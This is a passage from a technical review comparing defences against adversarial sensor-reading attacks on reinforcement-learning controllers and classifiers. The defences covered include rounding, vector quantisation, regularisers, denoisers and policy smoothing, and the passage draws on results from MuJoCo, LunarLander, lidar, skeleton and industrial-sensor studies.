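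Kresse and Lampert trained ten SAC agents for each of five robots and looked for the smallest settings that still matched ordinary networks:

| Robot | Bits per input | Bits per weight and internal value | Width of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3 | 2 | 128 |
| Ant | 3 | 2 | 64 |
| Humanoid | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Hopper | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 3 | 256 |

"Matched" is a generous standard here, since it means only that the average return lay within one standard deviation of the ordinary agents' average. The ordinary Hopper agents averaged about 2,700 with a standard deviation of 700, so a drop of a quarter would still have counted as a match.

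Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 readings of similar kinds, but one needs 8 levels per reading (three bits) and the other 256 (eight bits). How much rounding a controller can tolerate evidently depends more on what the robot has to do with the readings than on how many there are.

The inputs were also the part of the network most sensitive to rounding. When rounding everything to the same number of bits lowered the return, rounding the inputs was generally the cause. Kresse and Lampert explain that an input reading is often the only source of a particular piece of information, whereas deeper layers spread information over many values. Normalisation also helped. For DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, it lowered the return of ordinary networks but raised that of rounded ones.

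A long codebook would not fit on chips like these. The codebook for Ant is nearly two thousand times the size of the main memory blocks on the chip that Kresse and Lampert used.

### Why random noise is weaker evidence than an attack

Kresse and Lampert also added Gaussian noise to the normalised readings, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.5. At the higher noise levels, the controllers trained on rounded readings matched or beat the ordinary ones on every robot. Kresse and Lampert suggest that the policy learned to act similarly in neighbouring bins. This is also the most likely explanation for the Walker2d result of Luu and colleagues.

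The comparison can't show that rounding the inputs was responsible, because the rounded controllers also had low-precision weights and, in most cases, much smaller networks. Either difference could make a policy less sensitive. Kresse and Lampert mention noisier updates during training as another possible cause. A test that rounded only the inputs would separate these effects.

Noise is also a much milder test than an attack of the same size. Suppose that an action depends on the readings through weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$. An attacker who shifts every reading by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction changes the action by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Uniform random noise of up to $\varepsilon$ typically changes it by

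$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

because most of the random shifts cancel. If all weights are equally large, the attack is stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{3d}$, which is 3.5 for the pendulum's four readings and 18 for Ant's 111. Noise that changes independently at every step also tends to cancel over time, while an attacker can keep pushing the same way.

In Luu and colleagues' experiments with plain SAC on Ant, random noise lowered the return from 6859 to 5637, while the PA-AD attack, with the same budget, lowered it to −962.

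### How this fits with the LunarLander result

Rounding reduced the MuJoCo robots' clean return by at most 5%, but in the tests by Mohan and colleagues it probably reduced the SAC lander's by more than half. The robots' results under random noise suggest that training with the squeezer, the obvious explanation, isn't the main reason for this difference.

On Hopper and Walker2d, where bins are twice as wide as the budget, rounding errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and the Random attack adds errors with the same distribution. Plain SAC under the Random attack therefore roughly approximates plain SAC with rounding at deployment only. It lost 3% of its return on Walker2d and 15% on Hopper. On Ant and the pendulum, random errors several times larger than the rounding errors reduced the return by 18% and 8%. Adding these squeezers to an already trained controller would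 apparently have done moderate harm at worst. This may understate the harm, because rounding errors persist while a reading changes slowly, whereas the random errors are new at every step.

The two sets of experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Mohan and colleagues, LunarLander | Luu and colleagues, MuJoCo robots |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of levels | four bits over an unreported range | bin width chosen for each task from four candidates |
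| Level at zero | none, if the range is symmetric | yes, if the levels are multiples of the bin width |
| Effect of a small error in the action | can switch an engine on or off | slightly changes the force on a joint |
| Task | one soft landing decides much of the return | reward builds up at every step |
| Algorithms | DQN, PPO and SAC | SAC |
| Agents per condition | apparently one | five |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD and JSMA, static only | noise, three PGD attacks and a learned attacker, static and adaptive |
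| Largest budget for SAC | total length of 0.05 for FGSM and PGD | 0.05 to 1.0 on every reading |
| Score | return averaged over several budgets | return at one budget |

The differences in attacks and scoring explain why a defence could recover less of the score on the lander. The attacks cut the SAC lander's score by at most 41%, while PA-AD cut the return by 70% or more on the pendulum and all three of the legged robots. But those differences don't explain why the lander performed so much worse with rounding than with no defence.

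The choice of levels is a better explanation. Four bits can be enough, since Kresse and Lampert's policies for Walker2d and Ant worked with three. But those policies had trained with their levels, which covered the range that the robot used and included zero. If the lander's levels followed the declared ranges, its policy received about four values for each velocity, none of them zero. The task and the engines probably contribute as well.

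Two small experiments would separate the causes. One is to round the inputs to Luu and colleagues' plain SAC agents and measure their clean return, which requires no new training. The other is to train a lander from scratch with the same four-bit squeezer. If it still lands badly, the levels are too coarse for the task, and if it lands well, the original policy failed mainly because it had never seen rounded readings.

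## Comparisons with other defences on sensor vectors

Rounding gave its best results on Walker2d, probably because the policy had learned to react less to small changes in its input. Some other defences train the policy to do this directly. Others leave the policy unchanged and either repair its observations or add random noise to them to obtain a guarantee.

### Training a policy to tolerate false readings

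Zhang and colleagues, who formalised the threat model in 2020, also proposed a *regulariser*, an extra training penalty on policies that are easy to mislead. For each state $s$ in the training data, the program searches the permitted set $B(s)$ for the false state that changes the policy's choice of action the most. It then adds the size of that change to the quantity that training minimises:

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})\right)\right]$$

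The search works like the Action Diff attack and can use a few steps of PGD. The penalty follows from the same paper's bound on lost return, which tightens as the two action distributions grow more similar.

The regulariser does not account for how actions affect the system, a weakness Luu and colleagues also point out. In the example loop with $a = 1.2$, lowering the gain from 1.2 to 0.4 cuts the effect of a false reading on the action by two thirds, so the penalty falls. But the largest deviation the attacker can cause rises from $1.2\varepsilon$ to $2.0\varepsilon$, because the lower gain corrects deviations more slowly.

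Training against an attacker that learns by reinforcement, such as PA-AD, takes into account the consequences of falsified readings. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) first trains an attacker against the current policy, then trains the policy while that attacker falsifies its readings, and repeats. PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD as the attacker. Both methods require training a second agent and take many more training steps. The system also has to run under attack during training, which could damage a physical robot.

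### Robust training against vector quantisation

Luu and colleagues compared their vector quantisation with the regulariser and PA-ATLA on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They averaged the return over clean episodes, random noise and the deliberate attacks, which took the squeezers into account. Vector quantisation averaged 4216, the regulariser 4196, PA-ATLA 3824, rounding 3454 and plain SAC 2760.

The PA-ATLA average leaves out the Min Q attack because that attack needs a critic that rates individual actions, which PA-ATLA's agents don't have. Leaving Min Q out for the other two methods as well would raise their averages by about 40 points, so the omission slightly favours PA-ATLA but doesn't change the ranking.

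The near-tie between vector quantisation and the regulariser hides large differences:

| Robot | Defence | Clean return | Lowest return under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Vector quantisation | 4785 | 4103 |
| | Regulariser | 6626 | 1021 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5469 | 2986 |
| Hopper | Vector quantisation | 3253 | 2369 |
| | Regulariser | 3652 | 2504 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3449 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | Vector quantisation | 5455 | 4823 |
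| | Regulariser | 5895 | 4505 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4178 | 2248 |

The regulariser gave a higher clean return than vector quantisation on all three robots, and the difference on Ant was 38%. Under the worst attack, vector quantisation did much better on Ant, slightly better on Walker2d and slightly worse on Hopper. The average return over the three deliberate attacks that every method faced was 4139 for vector quantisation, 3632 for the regulariser and 3483 for PA-ATLA. Rounding had the lowest average, at 2536.

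Vector quantisation's lead is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Some of the attacks on it probably stalled because the gradient was zero, whereas attackers can use the gradient of a policy trained with the regulariser. The figures for robust training may be too high as well, since a search as thorough as the one by Andam and colleagues would probably find stronger attacks. PA-ATLA's low clean return on Walker2d could also be due to its learning algorithm, because the other agents all used SAC.

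### Robust training on a grid of zeros and ones

Ahmed (2026) tested the regulariser more recently in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, training four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking one another. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window with three layers, which mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. An observation is therefore 75 numbers, each 0 or 1. With ordinary PPO training, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals on clean observations, but only 2.5% did under the worst attack, which could change each number by up to 0.20.

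Ahmed combined the regulariser with attacked observations in part of each training batch and a milder penalty for reacting to random changes. Success under the worst attack rose to 59.2%, and clean success was 96.7%. Further training with a term that keeps the preferred action stable under Gaussian noise raised success under the worst attack to 77.5% (±6 points over three runs), with clean success at 95.0%.

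Ahmed generated the training attacks from a frozen copy of an ordinary policy. When the attacks came from the policy being trained, that policy soon collapsed into almost always choosing the same action in a given situation. Ahmed also kept the version of the policy that did best under attack, because the version with the best score without attacks was usually an early and fragile one.

Rounding would probably have done better here. An attack of 0.20 can raise a 0 to at most 0.20 or lower a 1 to at least 0.80, so rounding to the nearest whole number would restore the clean observation exactly. The ordinary policy would then return to 95.8% with no extra training. Ahmed deliberately put nothing between the sensor and the policy, so the study didn't test this. Its results show that robust training can work well, but the observations it used hardly need such training to withstand small changes.

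### Detecting and repairing false observations

The defence in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* works with a finished policy. A *detector* decides whether an observation looks false. If it does, a *denoiser* replaces it with an estimate of the true one. Both are autoencoders with a memory, so they judge each observation in the light of earlier ones. The team trained them in three steps:

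1. They ran the finished policy without attacks and recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 observations for each robot, or 20,000 episodes for the two most complex ones.
2. They trained the detector to reproduce these recordings. It raises an alarm when any reading in its reconstruction differs from the input by more than a set threshold.
3. They computed false versions of the recorded observations, using attacks much like Action Diff and Min Q, and trained the denoiser to recover the originals.

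The method's main advantage over ATLA is that no robot has to move under attack. However, the method needs ten to twenty million observations, which is three to ten times the number of steps on which Luu and colleagues trained their legged robots.

The tests covered five simulated robots, with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions. They used the two attacks from training, a learned attacker, and an attacker that plans a harmful sequence of actions and then looks for false readings that produce it. The table gives the lowest average return under any of the four attacks. None of the attacks took the defence into account.

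| Robot | TD3, no defence | TD3, defended | PPO, no defence | PPO, defended | ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 267 | 2219 | 217 | 2615 | 1761 |
| Walker2d | 187 | 4005 | −38 | 1393 | 1430 |
| HalfCheetah | 1017 | 8174 | 274 | 3765 | 4617 |
| Ant | −893 | 2137 | −351 | 1042 | 3765 |
| Humanoid | 420 | 4042 | 396 | 1695 | 2719 |

The defended agents also kept 91% to 100% of their clean return. The detector flagged at most 5% of clean observations, and a false alarm does little harm because the denoiser's output is usually close to the truth. In the tests by Mohan and colleagues, the detector that ruined the lander's score responded to an alarm by repeating an old observation.

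Under the attack that resembles Action Diff, the denoiser's output was off by 0.02 to 0.06 per reading on average, or roughly 15% to 40% of the attack budget. This is an advantage over rounding, which increases the error when added to a policy that is already trained.

The team judged the denoiser comparable to ATLA because the denoiser had the better worst case for five of the ten agents. But four of those five used TD3, while ATLA trains its policies with PPO. Among the PPO agents, ATLA had the better worst case on four of the five robots. The test also favours the denoiser because the attacks did not take it into account, whereas ATLA has no separate part that an attack could leave out.

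### Did the adaptive attack work?

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* also reports adaptive attacks, which target the denoiser and the policy together and try to avoid detection. The largest further loss of return was 28%, for the TD3 agent on Ant. But in 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, the return was higher than under the static attack. As with vector quantisation, these results don't show how the defence would perform against a good adaptive attack.

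The team blames the randomness in the autoencoders and the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. The attack's formula may be another reason. To avoid an alarm, the attacker should keep the detector's reconstruction close to the false observation. The formulas in the paper's appendix instead reward the attacker for moving the reconstruction away from the true observation, which doesn't ensure that it stays close to the false one and could set off the alarm.

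The simpler denoisers tested by Luu and colleagues lost most of their benefit under adaptive attacks. They corrected each observation without using earlier ones, so a denoiser with memory may well be more robust. Testing this would require a stronger attack.

### Random noise with a guarantee

None of these defences guarantees a useful minimum return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such a guarantee by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading, both in training and afterwards. Their attack budget $B$ covers the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

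$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

but may spend the budget at any time. Suppose that without an attack the noisy policy reaches some result, such as a total reward of at least 150, with probability $p$. Under any attack within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A policy that succeeds in 95% of episodes is certain to succeed in at least 87% if $B$ is half of $\sigma$, 74% if $B$ equals $\sigma$ and 36% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$. To turn this into a guarantee on the average return, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes without an attack, estimated the probability of reaching each possible total, and applied the formula to all of them.

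A similar guarantee already existed for image classifiers, but it doesn't apply directly here because it assumes that an attack shifts the Gaussian noise by a fixed amount. During an episode, an attacker can learn something about the earlier noise from the policy's actions and use it to choose the next false reading. The attacked observations over the whole episode then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution.

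The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. It then shows that, in the worst case, an attacker who adapts over time can do no more harm than one who uses the entire budget on a single reading at the first step. This holds because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the total size of the shift matters. The single-reading attack just shifts the noise, so the old argument applies again. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker reaches the limit exactly, so no better formula is possible without further assumptions about the task.

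### How large the guarantee is

Two of the tests, Cartpole and Mountain Car, used sensor vectors. Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, has four readings, and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must get up a hill, has two. On Cartpole, the guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The team reports no such advantage for Mountain Car.

The episode-wide budget makes the guarantee look stronger than it is by the standards of the other studies. An attacker who shifts each of $d$ readings by $\varepsilon$ at every one of $T$ steps needs a budget of

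$$B = \varepsilon\sqrt{dT}$$

For Cartpole, with 200 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the budget is 1.41. To keep a 99% success rate above 90%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.35. That is more than six times the tilt, in radians, at which the pole counts as fallen, and well above 0.8, the largest noise level in the Cartpole tests. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a standard deviation of 0.135 would be enough. Hopper has 11 readings and runs for up to 1,000 steps, so the attack by Luu and colleagues would need a budget of about 7.9.

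Kumar and colleagues had the same problem in Pong. The guarantee was useful for a single round but not for a full game, because it has to allow for tasks in which one false reading spoils all later rewards, whereas each round of Pong starts almost afresh.

An attack designed for the noisy agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Either the guarantee overstates the possible damage or the attack was weak, and the team couldn't tell which. The undefended Cartpole agent was far more vulnerable when it read the last five observations than when it read only the current one. Past readings can help a controller estimate the true state, but they also give an attacker more inputs to exploit.

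Gaussian noise guarantees that a very small attack can only slightly change the probability of any result. Rounding has no comparable guarantee for continuous readings, because the smallest push can move a reading just below a bin edge up a full level, which may change the action. A defender can check every rounded input the attacker could produce at a given state, but this certifies only the action at that state, not the return. The check also fails if any of these inputs leads to a different action, even when the choice of action hardly matters.

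The amount of noise matters too. Mohan and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to already trained controllers. If they had computed a guarantee, it would have covered a total attack budget of about 0.01 for the whole episode, which their larger attacks exceed in a single step.

### Attacks that build up over time

Temporal smoothing works best when false readings cancel out from one step to the next, but a planned attack can prevent this. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to generate such attacks. The transformer takes in the states, actions and false observations from the last 5, 10 or 20 steps and generates each change to be consistent with the earlier ones. A second network estimates how much harm an attack can do from the current state and steers the transformer towards the most harmful changes.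 Each change takes about two milliseconds to compute, so the attack could keep up with a controller that acts 50 times a second.

All the main tests used images, including the DeepMind Control Suite tasks (Hopper, Walker, Humanoid), where agents received stacks of four camera frames instead of joint readings. The team tested median filtering only on Pong, with a filter that compares neighbouring pixels, not successive readings. The table gives the range of average scores for four agents, where a perfect score is 21. Without a defence, FGSM and the time-correlated attack reduced all four agents' scores to about −20, while PA-AD reduced them to between −21 and −10.

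| Defence on Pong | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | Time-correlated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 18.2 to 20.0 | 17.7 to 18.7 | 9.0 to 11.3 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Regulariser | 18.9 to 20.2 | 17.4 to 20.0 | −8.1 to 1.3 | −9.5 to −1.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.9 to 21.0 | 16.1 to 19.2 | −7.4 to −4.6 | −12.1 to −8.0 |

The filter reversed almost all of the damage from FGSM and about 59% of the damage from the time-correlated attack. It also did better than either form of robust training, but that comparison is probably unfair. Nothing in the paper suggests that the attacks were designed to account for the filter, whereas an attack on a robustly trained policy automatically targets the whole defence.

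It is also doubtful that the attack gets past the filter because its changes are correlated over time. AdvRL-GAN, an older attack that doesn't model earlier changes, left the filtered agents with 3.4 to 4.7 points, almost the same as the new attack. A spatial filter treats each image separately, so there is no obvious reason for it to be especially weak against correlated changes.

A moving average of sensor readings should be much more vulnerable, since it passes on a constant offset in full. A direct test would run this attack, or one like it, against the lander with the three-step mean. He and colleagues did not try this, and the benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes no attacks planned several steps ahead.

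### Retraining, cost and protection

The next table compares the defences. The percentages for the first four come from experiments by Luu and colleagues on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. The clean return is relative to plain SAC, and the last column gives the share of its own clean return that each defence kept under the worst attack.

| Defence | Retraining | Clean return | Main extra cost | Guarantee | Kept under the worst attack |
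|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding in training | yes | 5% lower to 1% higher | about 2% more training time on Ant | none for continuous readings | 11% to 64% |
| Vector quantisation | yes | 6% to 30% lower | twice the training time on Ant | only if entries are far apart | 73% to 88%, perhaps too high |
| Regulariser | yes | 6% lower to 5% higher | a search for attacks during training | a very loose bound | 15% to 76% |
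| PA-ATLA | yes, under attack | 1% to 33% lower | a second agent to train | none | 54% to 73% |
| Detection and denoising | no | up to 9% lower | two more networks and millions of clean observations | a very loose bound | no convincing test |
| Policy smoothing | yes, with noise | depends on the noise | 10,000 test episodes | minimum average return for an episode-wide budget | at least the guaranteed return |

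Rounding is the least demanding of the defences that need retraining, but it also gives the least protection. The regulariser lowers clean return about as little as rounding does, and it retained more of that return under the most damaging attack on all three robots. Like rounding, it doesn't require running the system under attack, because the search for false states can use ordinary training data. It adds no computing time to the controller after training.

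Policy smoothing adds almost no computation in operation, since the controller only has to draw random numbers. Computing the guarantee takes time. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 test episodes take 20 to 33 minutes on Cartpole and about two hours on Mountain Car. Running that many on a physical robot could be impractical.

Luu and colleagues suggest combining squeezing with robust training but do not test the combination. With rounding, the regulariser would have to search over the rounded inputs the attacker can produce. In the running example, with four bits and a budget of 0.01, the policy would have to tolerate jumps of 0.133 in a reading, thirteen times the size of the original attack. Training the policy to tolerate the original attack on unrounded readings might be easier.

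## Choosing a defence by type of observation

Demontis and colleagues sorted more than 50 papers so that designers could match a defence to their system and the threat it faces. The type of observation also affects that choice, and many machines read something other than a camera image or a handful of numbers. A robot may navigate by a ring of distance readings, and a chemical plant may monitor for faults using the recent history of fifty sensors.

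Having more inputs helps an attacker, who is more likely to find one near a rounding boundary. But when many inputs reflect the same quantity, their rounding errors average out, which helps the defender. *Dithering Defense* (2026) uses this redundancy in images by passing each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours and then blurring the result. With two rounding levels, the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 27.5% without the blur and 89.3% with it. This method doesn't suit a short sensor vector, because its readings have no neighbours to take up the error.

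A filter over neighbouring values makes sense only if the values have a spatial order, so it suits pixels but not an angle listed between two velocities. The precision a task needs varies widely, even between similar robots such as Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The delay from a filter over time depends on the sampling rate, so the same three-step mean can suit the lander but not the car. Some readings are flags that can only be 0 or 1, and rounding repairs these without losing information.

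### Lidar and other range arrays

A lidar sensor uses laser light to measure distances in many directions. The robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) scans about seven times a second and takes 360 readings per scan. Its policy receives every tenth reading, along with a camera image. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a robot that navigates with 15 readings, about 13 degrees apart, and two numbers for the position of its goal.

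Neighbouring beams often hit the same wall, so a median across them is reasonable, but it can delete narrow objects if the beams are too far apart. At two metres, beams ten degrees apart land 35 centimetres from each other, so a chair leg may appear in only one reading, and a three-wide median would delete it. In the full scan, the beams land 3.5 centimetres apart, and the same filter keeps any object that two neighbouring beams hit. A designer should therefore filter the full scan before discarding most of it. Averaging three successive scans instead would add a delay of about 0.14 seconds.

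No published study appears to test rounding or filtering as a defence for a lidar-driven controller under deliberate attack. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024) adds random errors of up to five metres to the readings in part of the arena, which resembles a faulty sensor more than an attack. The available evidence comes from networks that interpret lidar scans without controlling anything.

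Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, tested a learned form of smoothing. Their network labels each point as road, car and so on, from a grid of distances with one row per laser. Given an attacked grid $Y_n$, the defence looks for a cleaner grid $Y_r$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|Y_n - Y_r\|^2 + \lambda R(Y_r) + \mu \|\nabla_h Y_r\|^2$$

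The first term keeps the result close to the input, the last penalises differences between horizontal neighbours, and $R$ is a learned measure of how unlike a normal scan the result is. On one set of recordings, PGD cut the labelling score from 0.527 to between 0.344 and 0.398, depending on the attack budget. The defence recovered 57% to 59% of the drop, while adversarial training recovered 40% to 48%. But the attack did not account for the smoothing, and the denoisers that Luu and colleagues tested on robots lost most of their benefit against an attack that accounted for the denoising.

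Gkillas and colleagues also found that shifting the original 3D points lowered the score by 16%, while altering the grid directly lowered it by 31%. Converting points to a grid rounds them, which probably weakened the attack on the points. A squeezer can't remove changes that an attacker makes after it has run.

The best evidence on plain rounding is *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022), which covers eight networks that find cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The attack ran 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 10 centimetres. The table gives the average score as a percentage of the clean score.

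| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Rounding coordinates to 1 cm | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Removing outlying points | 47.8 | 44.2 |
| Rotating the scene by 22.5 degrees | 59.9 | 47.8 |

Rounding was unlikely to help here because its bins were a tenth as wide as the perturbation budget. Rotation removes nothing from the input, but it did best against the static attack because that attack had been computed for the unrotated scene. Its advantage nearly disappeared when the attacker rotated the scene too.

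Some of these detectors also round much more coarsely by design, because they sort points into small boxes. One of them, SECOND, was trained with boxes of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres. It kept 71% of its score under a direct attack, but only 50% when the attacker computed the changes on PointRCNN, a detector that reads the points themselves. Athalye and colleagues list it as a sign of hidden gradients when attacks computed on a substitute network work better than attacks computed on the real one, so the direct attack overstated the protection from the boxes.

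### Motion-capture skeletons

A motion-capture skeleton lists the positions of a person's joints in three dimensions. With 25 joints, each frame holds 75 numbers, but if 24 bones of fixed length connect the joints, only 51 of those numbers can vary freely. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) argues that an inconspicuous attack must roughly preserve bone lengths and change joint angles and speeds only slightly. A defender could check for the same properties, which would catch careless attacks but not those that stay within those limits.

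*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.1, both during and after training. The full defence also replaces some of the network's internal values with entries from learned codebooks. The researchers added it to three networks that recognise actions and attacked each network on recordings it had classified correctly. All three gradient attacks used BPDA to get past the rounding. PGD had a budget of 0.01, and APGD-DLR, a version designed to cope with hidden gradients, had a budget of 0.005. SMART is designed for skeleton data. The table gives the results, in percent, for NTU-60, a collection covering 60 kinds of action.

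| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | PGD success | SMART success | APGD-DLR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkeletonCLR, none | 68.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| SkeletonCLR, rounded inputs | 70.6 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 59.9 |
| SkeletonCLR, full defence | 71.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 54.9 |
| AimCLR, none | 74.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| AimCLR, rounded inputs | 73.2 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 54.5 |
| AimCLR, full defence | 73.8 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 58.9 |
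| ActCLR, none | 80.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| ActCLR, rounded inputs | 76.3 | 72.7 | 99.6 | 41.3 |
| ActCLR, full defence | 77.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 41.4 |

PGD's single-digit success rates against the full defence are misleading, because APGD-DLR succeeded on 41% to 59% of the same recordings with half the budget. If both budgets limit the largest change to a coordinate, all the changes APGD-DLR found were also available to PGD, which missed most of them. The gap was wider for codebooks without input rounding, where PGD succeeded on at most 10% of recordings and APGD-DLR on at least 97%. The codebooks apparently do little except hide the gradient, although Chen, He and colleagues attribute the robustness mainly to bins that absorb the attack.

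Rounding the inputs seems to give some protection. With a budget of a twentieth of the rounding step, an attacker can push about one coordinate in ten across a rounding boundary, and the APGD-DLR attack failed on roughly half the recordings. Against networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it succeeded on 82% to 100%. But when the budget was a tenth of the step, even PGD broke the rounded networks on 73% to 84% of recordings.

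The team also ran BASAR, which uses no gradients. It starts from a recording that already fools the network and shrinks the difference from the original over 500 iterations. Rounding the inputs raised the average joint displacement remaining at the end from around 0.1 to around 0.4. PGD needed no more than 0.01 per coordinate for most recordings, so BASAR was far from finding the smallest changes, unless the two measures use different scales.

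Coarser steps made the full defence more effective throughout the range tested. For ActCLR, the success rate of the APGD-DLR attack fell from 93% at a step of 0.01 to 64% at 0.05 and 41% at 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by little more than a percentage point. Steps above 0.1 might work better still, but they were not tested.

If the joint coordinates are in metres, as is usual for skeleton recordings, rounding them to the nearest 0.1 moves a joint by up to five centimetres along each axis. A network can still recognise a hand wave from many joints over many frames, but a robot placing a tool in that hand may not tolerate this error. No test of rounding appears to cover a controller that reads skeletons.

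### Industrial and power-grid readings

Fault detection in factories combines many sensors with a short history. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used a simulated chemical plant with 52 sensors and gave each network the last 32 readings of every one, or 1,664 numbers. The networks had to recognise 28 types of fault. One of them was retrained on rounded data at several levels of coarseness:

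| Levels per reading | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 76 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 90 |

Rounding reduced performance substantially here, despite the large number of inputs and the retraining. Perhaps the faults first appear as small drifts in a few sensors, which rounding removes and the other readings can't replace. The rounding levels may also have covered too wide a range, as they probably did on the lander.

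The team chose 32 levels and ran six attacks, with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations. Rounding protected well against some attacks and poorly against others. Adversarial training on rounded data, with FGSM at a budget of 0.1, resisted most attacks except PGD with large budgets. Clean accuracy was 79% with 32 levels and 89% with 256. If 256 levels cover six standard deviations, they are only 0.024 apart, far too close to absorb a perturbation of 0.1. Most of the benefit with 256 levels must therefore come from the training or from gradients lost in the rounding step. The paper describes no way of carrying gradients through the rounding, so lost gradients remain a possible explanation.

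Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing over time more broadly in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*. They trained five kinds of network on 128 collections of recordings from medicine, engineering and other fields. They either smoothed the networks' inputs with a Gaussian filter or added noise to them, and computed the attacks through these defences. Averaged over the five networks, PGD succeeded on 64% of recordings without a defence, 54% with the filter and 51% with noise. The strongest attack succeeded on 72%, 65% and 64%, respectively.

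These gains are small, and a controller would probably gain less because it can't avoid delay by centring its filter on each moment, as a classifier with the whole recording can. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) uses smoothing only as one of six ways to vary the training data, then averages six networks, so it gives little evidence about how well a filter works on its own.

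Plants also have another kind of redundancy, because physical laws and control rules link sensor readings to the states of pumps and valves. In tests on water-treatment data, *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) found that simple rule checks caught 88% of attacks on the plant's anomaly detector. These checks add no error to clean readings, but an attacker who knows the rules can try to satisfy them.

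*The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024) studies attacks on a power-grid controller that charges and discharges a building's battery. Once an hour, the controller reads 31 numbers, of which six encode the time, 17 describe the weather and eight describe the building. The paper tests three defences: detectors, training against a learned attacker and a more robust set of actions. It doesn't test rounding or smoothing. Training against the attacker reduced the damage. A three-step mean would delay the readings by an hour, which may be harmless for slow changes in temperature but not for the battery's charge. The controller needs no sensor for the time if it has a clock that the attacker can't reach.

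### A defence for the lander's eight readings

LunarLander shows how a designer might choose a defence reading by reading. For the leg contacts, a threshold at 0.5 is enough.

The bin width for each of the other six readings should depend on how much error the controller tolerates in it. For a trained network, the designer can measure this by shifting one reading by a fixed amount for whole episodes, in both directions, and increasing the shift until the average return drops by more than an agreed margin, say ten points. No such measurements have been published, but the hand-written controller in the simulator's source file allows a rough calculation. Leaving aside the cap on its target tilt, it computes a steering signal $A$ and a lifting signal $H$ during flight:

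$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5x + v_x - \theta\right) - \omega, \qquad H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.55|x| - y - v_y\right)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocity, $\theta$ the angle and $\omega$ the angular velocity. The controller fires the main engine if $H$ is above 0.05 and larger than $|A|$. Otherwise it fires a side engine if $|A|$ is above 0.05. An error that moves a signal by 0.05 can therefore switch an engine on by itself, and the calculation treats an error of that size as the largest tolerable. Rounding errs by up to half a bin, so the widest acceptable bin is twice the largest tolerable error. The last two columns show how often an adaptive attacker could change the rounded reading at the smallest and largest budgets in the tests by Mohan and colleagues.

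| Reading | Tolerance | Widest bin | Four-bit bin, version 2 | Changeable at ε = 0.005 | Changeable at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 3% | 28% |
| Vertical position | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5% | 50% |
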